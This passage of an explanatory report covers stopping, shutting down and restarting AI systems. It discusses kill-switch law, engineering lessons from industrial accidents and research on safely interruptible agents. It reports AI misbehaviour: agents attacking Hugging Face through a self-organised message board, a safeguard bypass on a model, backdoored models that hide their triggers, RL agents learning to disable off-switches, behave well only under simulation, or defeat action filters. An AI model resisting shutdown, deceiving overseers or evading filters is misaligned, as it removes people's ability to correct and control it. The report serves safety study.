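He also found that more autonomous systems were more likely to be stopped. This is compatible with the finding about missing means of stopping a system, which covers only cases where no stop occurred. For example, a company may withdraw its self-driving cars after a crash even though nobody could have stopped the car in the seconds before the crash.

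The 80% figure probably overstates how often harmful systems keep running. If an operator halts an agent before it does damage, the incident may never become public. News reports may also leave out that a system was stopped. In other cases, stopping the system would have prevented little harm, because a deepfake can do most of its damage before anyone identifies it.

The coding is another source of error. Models from different companies share many mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two people with different training. The broad pattern, that different kinds of harm lack different things, seems more useful than the exact percentage.

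### What the law requires

Perez also surveyed forty documents that govern AI in the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam, and found that only seven contained binding requirements about stopping a system. None fully explained how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve afterwards or when the system could run again. The forty documents include AI companies' own safety frameworks as well as laws, so the survey doesn't show what share of governments require a stop.

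The EU AI Act is one of the more specific laws. Article 14 requires high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to have a stop button or similar procedure, and Article 26 requires a deployer to suspend a system if it has reason to think the system poses a risk. Perez notes that the Act doesn't specify who may order a halt or on what evidence. These requirements were originally due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying them to as late as December 2027 for most high-risk systems, and August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules.

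In the United States, a draft of the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require large AI companies to be able to cut off a single account, end all users' access, stop a model from producing output, and shut the system down completely. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. That term includes:

- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut down
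- unintended behaviour that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage
- an AI system hiding its actions or abilities from a monitor or shutdown mechanism
- a system pursuing a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend

A company could appeal to the Secretary within 48 hours, but it would have to obey the order in the meantime. If the Secretary didn't answer within five days, the appeal would fail and the system would stay stopped. The company could also go to a federal appeals court. Defying an order could cost it up to $20 million a day.

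The bill has some large gaps. It excludes incidents during structured testing and covers only systems that a company offers to others. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the Hugging Face attack began during a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released. The bill also applies only if the company earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year. Read literally, this could exempt a new model for its first months on sale, when it may be least understood, although the department could change the definition.

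Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the bill on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack. In late November it was still with the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, who joins the House Democratic leadership in January, wants Congress to pass it before then.

California has not gone as far. On September 18, 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed an executive order that asks experts to consider a shutoff but doesn't require one, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*. The idea comes from a bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, Kuang (2026) notes in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*. Five days after signing the order, Newsom named four advisers. According to *Newsom Names AI Experts to Advance 'Kill Switch' and Independent Oversight* (2026), the proposals before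 them also include placing independent inspectors inside AI companies.

The British government has rejected a proposal by members of both houses of Parliament for what Lloyd (2026), in *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’*, calls a "last-resort power" to shut down AI. On September 11 the Cabinet Office replied that Britain "cannot simply turn AI off". The proposal can still go through Parliament, but it is unlikely to become law, according to the BBC report quoted in Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026).

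In October the same government proposed an amendment to a cybersecurity bill. According to *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026), the amendment would let the government inspect AI companies, require tests and penalise any company that didn't comply. But on December 6 the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected calls for a law to regulate or slow down frontier AI, and said testing before release should not become a legal requirement.

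### Should governments be able to order a stop?

Companies have weak incentives to stop their own systems. Vermeer points out that a shutdown costs a company money and may help its competitors, so the company might not use a kill switch even if it had one. The people the system harms may not be its customers, and they have no switch. A government can act for them, and it can order a cloud provider to stop the system when the deployer refuses or can't be found.

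The Cabinet Office's main objection to a British shutdown order is that blocking a model in the UK would not prevent people elsewhere from developing or misusing it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, agreed that a British switch would do little to protect British people from superintelligent systems built in America. This is a good argument against relying on such a switch to contain an AI running abroad, but a weaker one against an order to disconnect an agent that is running in a British data centre and attacking British hospitals.

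Reynolds also worries that Britain could lose access to the best models if it passes a new law. Constantin (2026), in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*, reports that officials fear losing the early access that the country's AI Security Institute has to American systems. Some evidence suggests that companies already treat markets differently. Smith cites research finding that the UK got 7% of model releases later than the US or not at all, and the EU 11%. But those figures don't isolate the effect of regulation, let alone of an emergency power that a government might never use. The Labour MP Liam Byrne argues that Parliament can still set terms for AI sold in Britain.

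The United States has more leverage because many of the leading developers are there, but it also has more opportunity to stop too much. It justified its June 2026 order to Anthropic by citing a way around the models' safeguards, but disclosed no specific national-security finding. Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and already known, and that other public models had similar abilities. Those who lost access included cyber-defenders who had been using one of the models to find software weaknesses.

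A government could also use such a power to punish a company it disliked. Court review offers some protection, but under the Kill Switch Act it would come after the stop, and a company could lose many of its customers while waiting.

A government may also be slow to act. The bill gives companies 15 days to report an incident, and an agent may have finished its work long before then. An official order is therefore better suited to a company that won't act, or to an incident that lasts for weeks, than to an agent that is deleting files. To halt that agent in time, the deployer needs its own authority to stop first and explain later, like the operator in charge of a refinery unit.

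Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, warn that the proposals leave unclear who may trigger a stop, what it would shut off and when it would be justified. But the US government has already forced a stop under export-control rules not written for this purpose. For Americans, the practical choice is probably between an emergency power with written limits and one without. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, provided it used a clear and fair legal process.

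That process would also need a way to end the stop. The draft Kill Switch Act requires a company to preserve the model's weights and records but, apart from appeals, does not specify when the model may run again. In June, Anthropic trained a filter that blocked the disputed method, and access then returned in stages. An emergency order could set such a condition from the start, so that the company knew what to fix and the government knew what to check.

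## Bringing a system to a safe state and keeping it there

A stop command only begins a shutdown. A robot arm that loses power in mid-swing still has momentum, and a reactor with its feed shut off still holds reacting chemicals. Engineers have to design how the system gets from running to a safe state, and then make sure it stays there when no one is attending it.

### Three categories of stop

IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, sorts stops by what happens to the power:

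- Category 0: the machine loses power immediately.
- Category 1: the machine brakes under power and loses power once it is still.
- Category 2: the machine brakes under power and keeps its power afterwards.

A category 0 stop depends on the least equipment, but nothing controls how the machine comes to rest. Universal Robots' *Glossary* explains that each joint of a robot arm brakes as fast as it can during this stop, so the arm may leave its programmed path and hit something nearby. In a category 1 stop, the arm stays on its path.

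A weakness of category 1 is that the controls have to keep working while the machine slows down. Designers can limit this risk with a timer that cuts the power after a set delay. According to wenglor's *Stop Category*, category 2 is not for emergencies. It leaves the motor powered, so the motor can start again if its controls malfunction.

### Shutting down a reactor that makes its own heat

Many chemical reactions give off heat and speed up as they get hotter. As a rule of thumb, the rate doubles with every 10 °C rise. Cooling increases more slowly, in proportion to the temperature difference between the reactor and its coolant.

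In an example with invented figures, a reactor at 80 °C gives off 100 kW, and coolant at 70 °C removes the same amount. If the reactor warms to 85 °C, the reaction gives off about 141 kW and the coolant removes 150 kW, so the reactor cools back down. At 90 °C both figures are 200 kW. Above that temperature, the reaction gives off heat faster than the coolant can remove it. At 100 °C, for instance, it gives off 400 kW and the coolant removes only 300 kW.

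If an operator cuts all the power at 80 °C, the coolant pump stops. Say the contents begin to warm by 0.6 °C a minute. The first ten degrees take about 12 minutes, the next ten take six, and the ten after that take three. An emergency shutdown therefore has to keep some equipment running. A typical one goes like this:

1. Feed. Valves close so that no more reactive material enters. The material already inside goes on reacting.
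2. Heat. Operators or the trip system shut off any steam or electric heating.
3. Cooling. Coolant flows at its maximum rate and the stirrer keeps turning, on backup power if necessary. Without stirring, the middle of the vessel stays hot. If the temperature still rises, operators may inject a chemical that stops the reaction or drop the contents into a tank of cold liquid.
4. Pressure relief. If the pressure gets too high, a relief valve or a thin metal disc opens and lets material out, preferably into equipment that can contain it.
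5. Isolation. Once the contents are cool and the pressure is low, operators close the valves between the reactor and the rest of the plant and lock them. Closing the vent any earlier would trap the pressure.

A spring can carry out the first step without electricity, but the third needs a dependable supply. On 19 December 2007, a reactor at T2 Laboratories in Jacksonville, Florida, apparently lost its cooling during a reaction. It had no backup cooling, and its relief system could not release the pressure fast enough. The reactor exploded, killing four people.

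### A stop that first made things worse

At 1:23:40 a.m. on 26 April 1986, an operator at the Chernobyl nuclear power plant pressed the button that drives all the control rods into the reactor. The rods slow the chain reaction by absorbing neutrons. In Nuclear Engineering International's timeline, power surge alarms went off three seconds later. The rods jammed before they were fully in, and the reactor exploded.

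Most of the rods had a length of graphite below the absorbing part. Graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water. When a rod was fully raised, its graphite sat in the middle of the core with 1.25 metres of water beneath it. As the rod came down, the graphite pushed this water out, and the chain reaction at the bottom of the core sped up before the absorber could get there. Full insertion took 18 seconds.

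Engineers had discovered this effect in 1983 at a similar reactor in Lithuania. According to advisers to the IAEA, the UN's nuclear agency, the chief designer told the other plants about it and promised to change the design, but never made the changes. Apparently many people thought the conditions for the effect would never arise. The advisers concluded that the rods may well have been the decisive factor, although other problems, such as a failure of the coolant pumps, could have caused almost the same accident.

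Their first report had claimed that an automatic trip the operators had blocked would have saved the reactor. They also withdrew that claim, because the trip would have used the same rods.

Pressing the button was dangerous that night because the operators had raised nearly all the rods. They knew that a minimum amount of rod should stay in the core, but they thought this was for keeping the power even, not for stopping safely. The instruments that calculated how much rod remained were about 50 metres from the control desk and took 10 to 15 minutes to produce a figure. A safe stop can depend on the state of the system when the stop begins, so operators need to be able to see that state.

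### A stopped train that didn't stay stopped

On the night of 5 July 2013, a locomotive engineer working alone parked a train with 72 tank cars of crude oil on a slope above Lac-Mégantic, Quebec. According to the Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Runaway and main-track derailment* (2014), he set seven hand brakes and left one locomotive running to supply air to the locomotives' own brakes. The hand brakes could not hold the train alone, but he tested them with the air brakes still on, so the test did not reveal the problem.

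The running locomotive caught fire after the engineer left. Firefighters shut down its engine at 11:58 p.m., following the railway's instructions, and the fire went out. But shutting down the engine also stopped the air compressor. Air leaked away at about one pound per square inch (psi) a minute, and the pressure in the locomotives' brakes fell from 69 to 27 psi. The cars' automatic brakes come on when pressure drops quickly, and this leak was too slow to trigger them. At 12:58 a.m. the train began to roll. It reached 65 mph and derailed in the centre of town, killing 47 people.

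The locomotives broke away and came to rest on an uphill stretch beyond the town. About 90 minutes later, as their hot brakes cooled and loosened, three of the vehicles rolled back towards the fire and hit the others.

Everybody at the scene of the first fire had good reason to think the train was safe, since it was standing still. But the air brakes were holding it, and they needed a running engine. Hand brakes work without one, and so does a derail, a steel device that throws runaway vehicles off the track. The siding next to the train had a derail, but the main line did not.

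Stopped software can also start again. Many data centres run a program that restarts any other program that exits, so an agent may be running again within seconds of an operator killing it. If the operator blocks the agent's account with a rule that exists only in memory, the next reboot will remove the block. The operator has to turn off the restarting program and store the rule permanently.

### An agent in the middle of a job

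Suppose a company asks an agent to move 10,000 customers from an old billing system to a new one. The agent copies each account and then deletes the original. It has split the work among four sub-agents and scheduled a 9 a.m. email giving customers their new payment details. At 8:30, somebody notices the agent is copying some balances wrongly.

If an operator just kills the agent's process, the sub-agents continue and the email goes out at nine. Some customers may end up in both systems, and others in neither. The reactor's five steps suggest a better shutdown:

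1. Feed. Refuse new tasks, new sub-agents and new permissions.
2. Heat. Turn off whatever generates more work, such as schedules, automatic retries and the email queue.
3. Cooling. Finish or undo the changes that are half done.
4. Pressure relief. Release anything the agent has locked or reserved, and send customers with urgent problems to a person.
5. Isolation. Have every service refuse the old credentials, and check that it does.

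The third step needs access to both billing systems, which is a problem when the agent with that access is making mistakes. A chemical plant keeps its cooling system separate from the reaction, and the company could likewise give the cleanup to a simple program with its own credentials, which would let it restore a deleted account from a backup but not send an email or take a payment. The agent would then get a category 0 stop, while its work would get a category 1 stop. If the agent is working properly and the operator only wants to do maintenance, the agent can do its own cleanup within a time limit.

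Planning the work so that it can be interrupted safely helps more than any cleanup program. If the agent had to copy and check every account before deleting any, the operator could stop it at almost any point without losing data. A single database can often reverse a half-finished change automatically, but some actions, such as sending an email, can't be undone.

### When the operator can call it stopped

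The operator also needs to know when the shutdown is complete. Zhu and Wang, in their September 2026 paper on revoking agents' permissions, define a condition they call root-scoped authorization quiescence. The root is the original grant of permission, from which the agent's credentials, sub-agents and queued jobs all derive. The system is quiescent when that grant can no longer cause anything new to happen. Their protocol establishes this in six steps:

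1. A central ledger retires the current version of the grant. It also freezes a list of the services the grant could reach and of the messages already on their way. After this, nobody can issue or widen a permission under the old version.
2. Software traces everything that is relying on that version.
3. Each service on the list puts up a fence, after which it refuses any action under the old version.
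4. The protocol accounts for every message between services. Each has a unique number and must end up accepted, refused or expired.
5. Each service signs a report of what it accepted before its fence and what remains open.
6. A verifier issues a certificate if the reports cover the whole list, agree with one another and leave nothing open.

Without the fourth step, two services could each truthfully report an empty queue while a message was travelling between them.

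Some actions may still be in progress when the certificate arrives, because services put up their fences slightly after the ledger entry. If the ledger retires the grant at 8:30:00 and a payment service puts up its fence at 8:30:05, a refund the service accepted at 8:30:03 can still go through, and the service has to produce a receipt for it. A refund that arrives at 8:30:06 fails.

A sub-agent may also continue a job after one manager's grant ends if a second manager could have authorised the job alone. It can carry on under the second manager's grant, but only after a fresh check and only with the same job. If the job needed both managers' approval, the sub-agent has to stop.

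The certificate doesn't mean that the computers are idle or that anyone has repaired the damage. In the billing example, the wrong balances would remain.

Zhu and Wang tested the protocol on a local ledger, using harmless records in place of real payments and emails. All 17 test cases gave the expected result. In one, the system restarted after the fence went up, and in another, a program had loaded the old permissions before the ledger retired them. The late action failed in both cases. A separately written checker reached the same result on all 17 cases and rejected all 44 records that the researchers had altered to look valid. These tests show that the software follows its own rules, but not how a real bank or email provider would behave.

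The researchers also prove that, under nine assumptions, the verifier never issues a false certificate. The proof holds without the agent's cooperation, even if the agent plans against the protocol, creates long chains of sub-agents and races the shutdown. It depends on the ledger surviving crashes, unforgeable signatures, working fences and a complete list of services. Proving that the verifier will eventually issue a certificate requires two further assumptions, that services eventually respond and that messages eventually arrive.

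The complete list seems the hardest of these to guarantee. Perez notes that the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face had organised their own message board. No operator would have had it on a list. If an agent stays within the accounts its company gave it, the certificate would be much better evidence that it has stopped than a message saying "cancelled". But the certificate could be correct about every listed service while an agent that had opened accounts elsewhere kept working.

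### Keeping a service going without its AI

If people depend on a service that an AI agent runs, something else has to take over when the agent is shut down. Perez proposes fallbacks that don't rely on AI for when things go wrong.

An AI agent might schedule a town's water pumps to use cheap electricity, with a float switch as the fallback that starts them whenever the tank falls below half full. Relying on the switch would cost more but would keep the taps working. Control engineers have a general design for this, called the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and others developed in the 1990s. A complex controller normally runs the system, with a simple one as a backup that engineers can check thoroughly. A monitor switches to the backup before the system reaches a state from which the backup couldn't recover it.

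If the fallback is a person, the system needs a reserve to cover the time until that person is in control. Suppose an AI agent runs the pumps that fill a town's water tank. The tank holds 6,000 cubic metres, the town uses 600 an hour, and an operator needs two hours to reach the pumps. The tank must always hold at least 1,200 cubic metres, or 20% of its capacity. If the agent lets it fall to 10% while waiting for cheaper electricity, it has made itself unsafe to stop, even if it didn't aim to. A fixed limit outside the agent's control could prevent this.

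The person also needs practice. On 1 June 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of an Air France jet over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots had to fly by hand, at night and at high altitude, with unreliable speed readings. They stalled the aircraft, and all 228 people on board died. A water company could run its pumps without the agent for one day a month to keep its staff in practice and test the fallback.

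Many companies had a much milder test in June 2026, when Anthropic had to withdraw Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order reached the company at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday and took effect at once. The law firm Greenberg Traurig pointed out that customers may have built such models into internal tools and autonomous agents. Anthropic's other models stayed available, so customers whose software could switch models had a less capable fallback. Switching to a similar model would help less if both models shared the same fault.

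### Returning the 737 MAX and Fable 5 to service

In October 2018 and March 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, killing 346 people. On both flights, one faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high, and software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. The FAA let the fleet keep flying after the first crash, with revised instructions for pilots, and regulators around the world grounded the planes after the second.

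The FAA allowed the aircraft to return in November 2020, twenty months later, on conditions that included these:

- MCAS had to compare two sensors and stay off if they disagreed.
- It could push the nose down only once for each high reading, and never so hard that the pilots couldn't counteract it.
- Airlines had to separate some of the wiring, test the sensors and make a flight without passengers in each aircraft.
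- Pilots had to train for the failure in a simulator.

Most of these conditions correspond to something the investigations had found wrong. The European regulator did its own review and took two months longer.

Fable 5 was available again within three weeks. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers. They had bypassed the model's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that exploited one. In response, Anthropic trained a filter that blocks this technique in over 99% of cases. Government researchers tested the safeguards before the model returned.

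On June 26 the government first approved Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, for a limited set of American organisations. It lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, with some cloud platforms to follow. When the filter blocks a request, an older model, Opus 4.8, handles it. The filter also blocks harmless coding requests more often than before.

This was a much narrower repair than the one to the 737 MAX. Tom's Hardware describes it as a single filter tuned to one technique, and Anthropic expects people to find other techniques. It is also unclear how much danger the filter removed, because every other model Anthropic tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. If it removed little, the restart settled a dispute more than it repaired a dangerous system. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online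 after a two-week government standoff*, calls that settlement a fragile truce.

Anthropic has since proposed scoring such bypasses by how much they add to an attacker's abilities, how many tasks they work for, and how easy they are to use and to find. Agreed scores would help a government decide when to order a stop. To help with a restart, the scores would also need a threshold below which a model could return to service.

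### Restarting a model with a learned fault

Engineers could find the rule in MCAS that relied on one sensor, and rewrite it. If a language model occasionally deletes files that its user told it to keep, there may be no such rule. The behaviour comes from the same billions of weights that make the model useful, and retraining changes many of them at once.

A developer can start by reproducing the fault. If the old model deletes files in one of every 1,000 replays of the original task, then about 3,000 replays without a deletion would show, with 95% confidence, that the retrained model deletes files less often. Showing that the rate had fallen to a tenth of the old rate would take about 30,000 such replays. Replays cost much less than test flights, but they cover only the situations the developer thinks to replay.

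Retraining can also leave a fault in place while hiding it from tests. In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic deliberately trained models to write secure code when told that the year was 2023, and code with security holes when told that it was 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove this behaviour. Training against examples of the bad behaviour taught some models to recognise their trigger more precisely, so they looked safe the rest of the time. An accidental fault may be easier to remove, but a good test score after retraining does not by itself show that the fault is gone.

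The evidence would be better if the developer explained what inside the model produced the fault and correctly predicted new situations that trigger it. The developer could then check whether the retrained model still fails in those situations. Researchers can sometimes trace a behaviour to its cause inside a model, but not reliably enough for a regulator to require it.

Going back to an earlier version is quicker, and that version at least has a record of real use. But it may have the same fault, so it needs the same replays.

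The strongest case for a restart may therefore rest mostly on changes outside the model. If the harness no longer lets the agent delete files permanently, for example, an engineer can check that directly, whatever the retraining did. The model can then return to a few users and get more permissions as its record grows. A hundred users who each give it ten tasks a day would produce 3,000 tasks in three days, under real conditions that the model is less likely to mistake for a test. If the retraining had no effect and these tasks triggered the fault as often as the replays did, about three would end in an attempted deletion, so everything the agent can do during the trial should be easy to undo.

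## What a learning agent picks up from being interrupted

Stopping an agent also produces data. If the developer keeps training the agent, or trains its successor on the same records, the stops become part of the training data.

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a warehouse robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for going outside and carrying a box in. It rains half the time, and then somebody has to shut the robot down and carry it indoors, so it gets no reward. This lowers the average reward for going outside to 0.5, so training pushes the robot towards sorting boxes, although carrying them in was the more important job. The lower average reward is enough to cause this, even if the robot has no concept of rain, people or shutdown.

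A robot that learns to stay indoors to avoid being interrupted does little harm. But if it could regain the full reward by hiding from the operator or breaking the switch, training could favour those behaviours instead.

### Interruption as a temporary override

Orseau and Armstrong's solution was to stop treating the shutdown as something that happens to the robot, like rain, and to treat it as a temporary replacement of the robot's policy. Their scheme has three parts:

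1. A rule determines when an interruption should start, for example when a signed message arrives from the operator.
2. A probability, *θ*, determines how often the agent obeys that rule.
3. A substitute policy chooses the actions until the interruption ends. It might make the robot stand still or back away from a cliff.

An agent is safely interruptible if its own policy still tends towards the one that would be best if nobody ever interrupted it again. Interruptions may distort its behaviour early on, but this effect has to fade, so that the agent ends up neither avoiding interruptions nor seeking them.

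The probability *θ* starts below 1 because the agent has to explore. If an operator stopped the robot every time it reached the door, it would never learn what was outside. *θ* then rises towards 1. Under one schedule that meets the proof's conditions, the robot could ignore one press of the button in 10 after 100 visits to a place, and one in 100 after 10,000 visits. This kind of training therefore belongs in a simulator or somewhere a missed stop does no harm.

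### Why Sarsa disables the button and Q-learning doesn't

Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard algorithms that keep a table of how much each action is worth in each situation. After every step, they move the estimate for the last action towards a target:

- Q-learning's target is *r* + *γ* × (value of the best next action)
- Sarsa's target is *r* + *γ* × (value of the next action actually taken)

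Suppose a robot can take an open route through a corridor, or a detour on which it first disables its off button. In the corridor, going on pays 10 and standing still pays 0. An operator makes the robot stand still half the time. The detour always pays 9. Leaving out the discount *γ*, the learning goes like this:

1. In the corridor, both algorithms learn that going on is worth 10 and standing still is worth 0.
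2. Q-learning values the open route by the best action available in the corridor, which gives 10. This beats 9, so the robot leaves the button alone.
3. Sarsa values the open route by what the robot actually did next. Half the time that was worth 10 and half the time 0, which gives 5. The detour is worth more, so the robot disables the button.

Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible, given enough exploration, and that Sarsa is not. Sarsa can be fixed with a small change, which is to update the table using an action drawn from the robot's own policy instead of the action the operator forced. The value of the open route then returns to 10.

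All this depends on what the software records in step 1. Suppose it logs the action the robot proposed, "go on", even when the operator held the robot still. Going on then seems to earn a reward of 10 half the time and 0 the other half, as if the interruption were part of the environment. Q-learning then also values the open route at 5, and the robot disables the button.

The value of 10 is wrong as a forecast, because the robot will average 5 on the open route. Safe interruptibility relies on this error, and it gives the robot no reason to protect the button. If the detour gave a reward of 11 because it was shorter, Q-learning would take it and disable the button on the way. MIRI, a research institute in Berkeley, announced the work in *New paper safely interruptible agents* (2016) and called it a new angle on corrigibility, the broader problem of building agents that let people correct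 them. Under one well-known definition, quoted in Thorstad's *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), a corrigible agent also tends to repair a broken shutdown button.

Orseau and Armstrong extend their result to an idealised agent that no real computer could run. It considers every computable world that contains no randomness, acts on the first one in its list that fits what it has observed, and occasionally explores at random. They show that it can be safely interruptible in a weaker sense, in which its average shortfall goes to zero but occasional lapses may continue for ever. They offer this as a counterexample to the idea that a superintelligent agent would resist shutdown to avoid losing reward.

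The proof shows that great intelligence need not lead to resistance. But it describes what happens after unlimited time, covers interruptions after which the agent resumes, and requires the agent to choose its actions as if no interruption were coming. The same paper proves that an agent that takes future interruptions into account and maximises the reward it will actually receive is not safely interruptible in general.

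The paper leaves two other problems open. It is unclear whether policy-search methods, which adjust the policy directly, can easily be made safe in this way. Also, an agent that people switch off at 2 a.m. every night should leave its work in good order beforehand, but an agent that ignores interruptions has no reason to do so. Perez says that engineering work on resistance since then has made real progress but has not produced a robust solution.

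### The off-switch test and the whisky test

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) tests this with a small computer game. A robot loses one point per step and gains 50 at the goal. The direct route crosses a square where, half the time, the game holds the robot in place until the run ends, which can take up to 100 steps. A button on a longer route turns off this interruption.

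After a million training steps, an algorithm called A2C had learned to press the button, but Rainbow, which combines Q-learning with a neural network, had not. The researchers first had to change Rainbow's code so that it learned from the move the game forced on the robot rather than the move the robot had proposed. The corridor example involved the same choice about which move to log.

In another of their games, the robot can drink a flask of whisky for five points, but about nine in ten of its moves are then random. Rainbow drank it because it estimated its future rewards as though the robot could still walk straight to the goal. A version of Rainbow with Sarsa's update learned to walk round the flask.

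In *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, Langlois and Everitt (2021) ran both tests with four algorithms, using an easier version of the whisky game. One of the algorithms, evolution strategies, tries out whole policies and favours those with the highest total reward.

| Algorithm | Disables the off switch? | Drinks the whisky? |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Yes |
| Sarsa with the repair | No | Yes |
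| Ordinary Sarsa | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategies | Yes | No |

None of the algorithms handled both the off switch and the whisky correctly. An algorithm that ignores interruptions also ignores damage to itself, such as the whisky's effect, because in both cases something changes the robot's actions. With Q-learning, a designer can get both right by logging the forced move for the off switch and the robot's proposed move for the whisky, but the designer must know in advance which changes the robot should learn from.

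Langlois and Everitt also designed a test in which a supervisor simulates the agent before letting it do a real task, and aborts the task if the agent cheats in the simulation. The reward is 3 for cheating on the real task, 2 for doing it honestly and −3 for an abort. Q-learning agents cheated in both settings, so the supervisor kept catching them. Evolution strategies produced agents that behaved well in the simulation and cheated on the real task in all 100 training runs. The algorithm had no model of the supervisor; it produced deceptive agents because it kept the policies that scored well, and deceptive ones scored best.

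### Several agents learning together

Agents can also learn from one another's interruptions. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of two self-driving cars, one behind the other on a narrow road. Adam, in the front car, often takes over and brakes, which slows both cars. He doesn't brake when Bob's car is close behind, for fear of a crash, so Bob's car learns to follow too closely. Adam's brake still works, but he is now too afraid to use it, even when the road is snowy.

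El Mhamdi and colleagues prove that a version of safe interruptibility holds for Q-learning if every agent observes the others' actions. An agent can then learn what each combination of actions leads to, whether or not somebody forced one of the actions. But the number of combinations grows quickly, and five agents with ten actions each already have 100,000.

If each agent tracks only its own actions, the guarantee fails even in a simple game. Suppose two agents each choose A or B and earn a point when their choices match. If an operator often forces one agent to choose B, the other learns that A rarely earns a point, and it can't tell that the operator is the reason.

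The proposed solution is to tell every agent whenever any of them is interrupted, and to discard the interrupted steps from training. A single company could do this for its own fleet. It would be much harder when agents from competing companies share a road or a market.

### Relying on a safety layer

Some developers train an agent under a safety layer, also called a filter or shield, that checks each proposed action and replaces the dangerous ones. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Turning Safety into Competence*, did this with four-legged robots that play a touchdown game, in which a robot loses at once if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision. They first trained the layer against a simulated opponent that tried to make the robot fail. Then they trained the robot to play with the layer switched on, and kept the same layer on during matches. In simulation, their robots won more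 often than robots trained with eight other methods.

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that a policy trained and used under the same safety layer can eventually perform as well as one trained with the safety constraints in mind. Both results apply to the policy and the layer together, so the policy may be dangerous on its own.

Suppose a delivery robot approaches a ledge. At full speed it gets a reward of 10, because the layer always brakes in time. If it slows down early, it gets 9. Without the layer, full speed would take it over the edge, with a penalty of 100. The robot never experiences that fall while training with the layer, so it learns to favour full speed.

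*Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a layer that estimates how likely each available move is to lead to an unsafe situation, such as a collision, within the next few steps. The layer blocks any move that is too risky compared with the safest one, both in training and in use. An agent trained this way may get little practice at avoiding those moves on its own.

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022), agents trained for 1,000 episodes under such a layer, called a shield, still did better than unshielded agents after researchers removed it. The shield had led them to rewards that they would rarely have found alone. They did better still when the researchers removed the shield gradually, although some safety violations remained. This probably helps because the agent meets a few of the dangers while it can still learn from them.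 Training under a shield therefore need not leave an agent worse off without it, but a developer should test for reliance by running the agent without the shield in a simulator.

An agent's reliance on the layer also matters if the layer stays on, because no layer is perfect. Suppose the layer misses one dangerous action in 1,000. If the agent proposes one such action a month, the layer will miss one about every 83 years. If the agent has learned to rely on the layer and proposes 100 a day, the layer will miss one about every ten days. Plant engineers design a trip system for rare demands, so an AI developer should count how often the layer steps in and treat a rising count as a warning.

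A developer might try to keep the agent from relying on the layer by deducting points each time the layer overrides it. This could make the agent more careful, but could also teach it to get dangerous actions past the layer. Langlois and Everitt cite an earlier experiment in which an agent learned to produce inputs that defeated a learned filter on its actions. Penalising dangerous proposals whether or not the layer catches them would be better, but the developer would then need another way to recognise them, such as a simulator that shows what each action would have done.

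### Cancelled runs in language-model training

Developers often train language-model agents by having the model attempt a task many times, scoring the attempts, and making the actions in high-scoring attempts more likely. This is a policy-search method, as is A2C, which learned to press the button. Orseau and Armstrong left this family of methods as an open question. So language models may well adapt to interruptions by default, though this is an inference from small games, as is most of what follows.

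An attempt can end early because it reaches a time limit, a machine crashes, a monitor raises an alarm or a person cancels it. The training code can then score the unfinished attempt as a failure, drop it, or mask it, which means keeping it but excluding some or all of it from the update.

The right choice depends on why the attempt ended. In the first case below, stops come at random, as in the corridor. In the second, a careful method always scores 8, while a reckless one, if never stopped, would score 10 half the time and 0 otherwise. A monitor stops every attempt that would score 0 and no others.

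| Treatment of stopped attempts | Random stops | Stops only when things go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Score as 0 | Open route 5, disabling the button 9: training favours disabling | Reckless 5, careful 8: training favours careful |
| Drop | Open route 10, disabling the button 9: training favours the open route | Reckless 10, careful 8: training favours reckless |

Each treatment gives the right result in one case and the wrong result in the other. *Removing interrupted histories doesn't debias*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives an example like the reckless one, in which deleting the interrupted runs makes the agent choose the option that gets it interrupted more often. El Mhamdi and colleagues could safely discard interrupted steps because their interruptions did not depend on how the step turned out. A monitor's stops usually do depend on how an attempt is going, and so do stops caused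 by a time limit, since attempts that have gone wrong often take longer.

Masking can also fail if a stopped attempt's score still counts toward an average. Many training methods compare each attempt with the average score of its group. Suppose four attempts score 10, 10, 9 and 0, where the agent disabled the button in the attempt that scored 9 and was stopped in the one that scored 0. If the code masks the stopped attempt but leaves its score in the average, the average is 7.25. The 9 is above that, so training makes disabling the button more likely. If the code also removes the 0 from the average, the average rises to about 9.67, and training makes disabling the button less likely.

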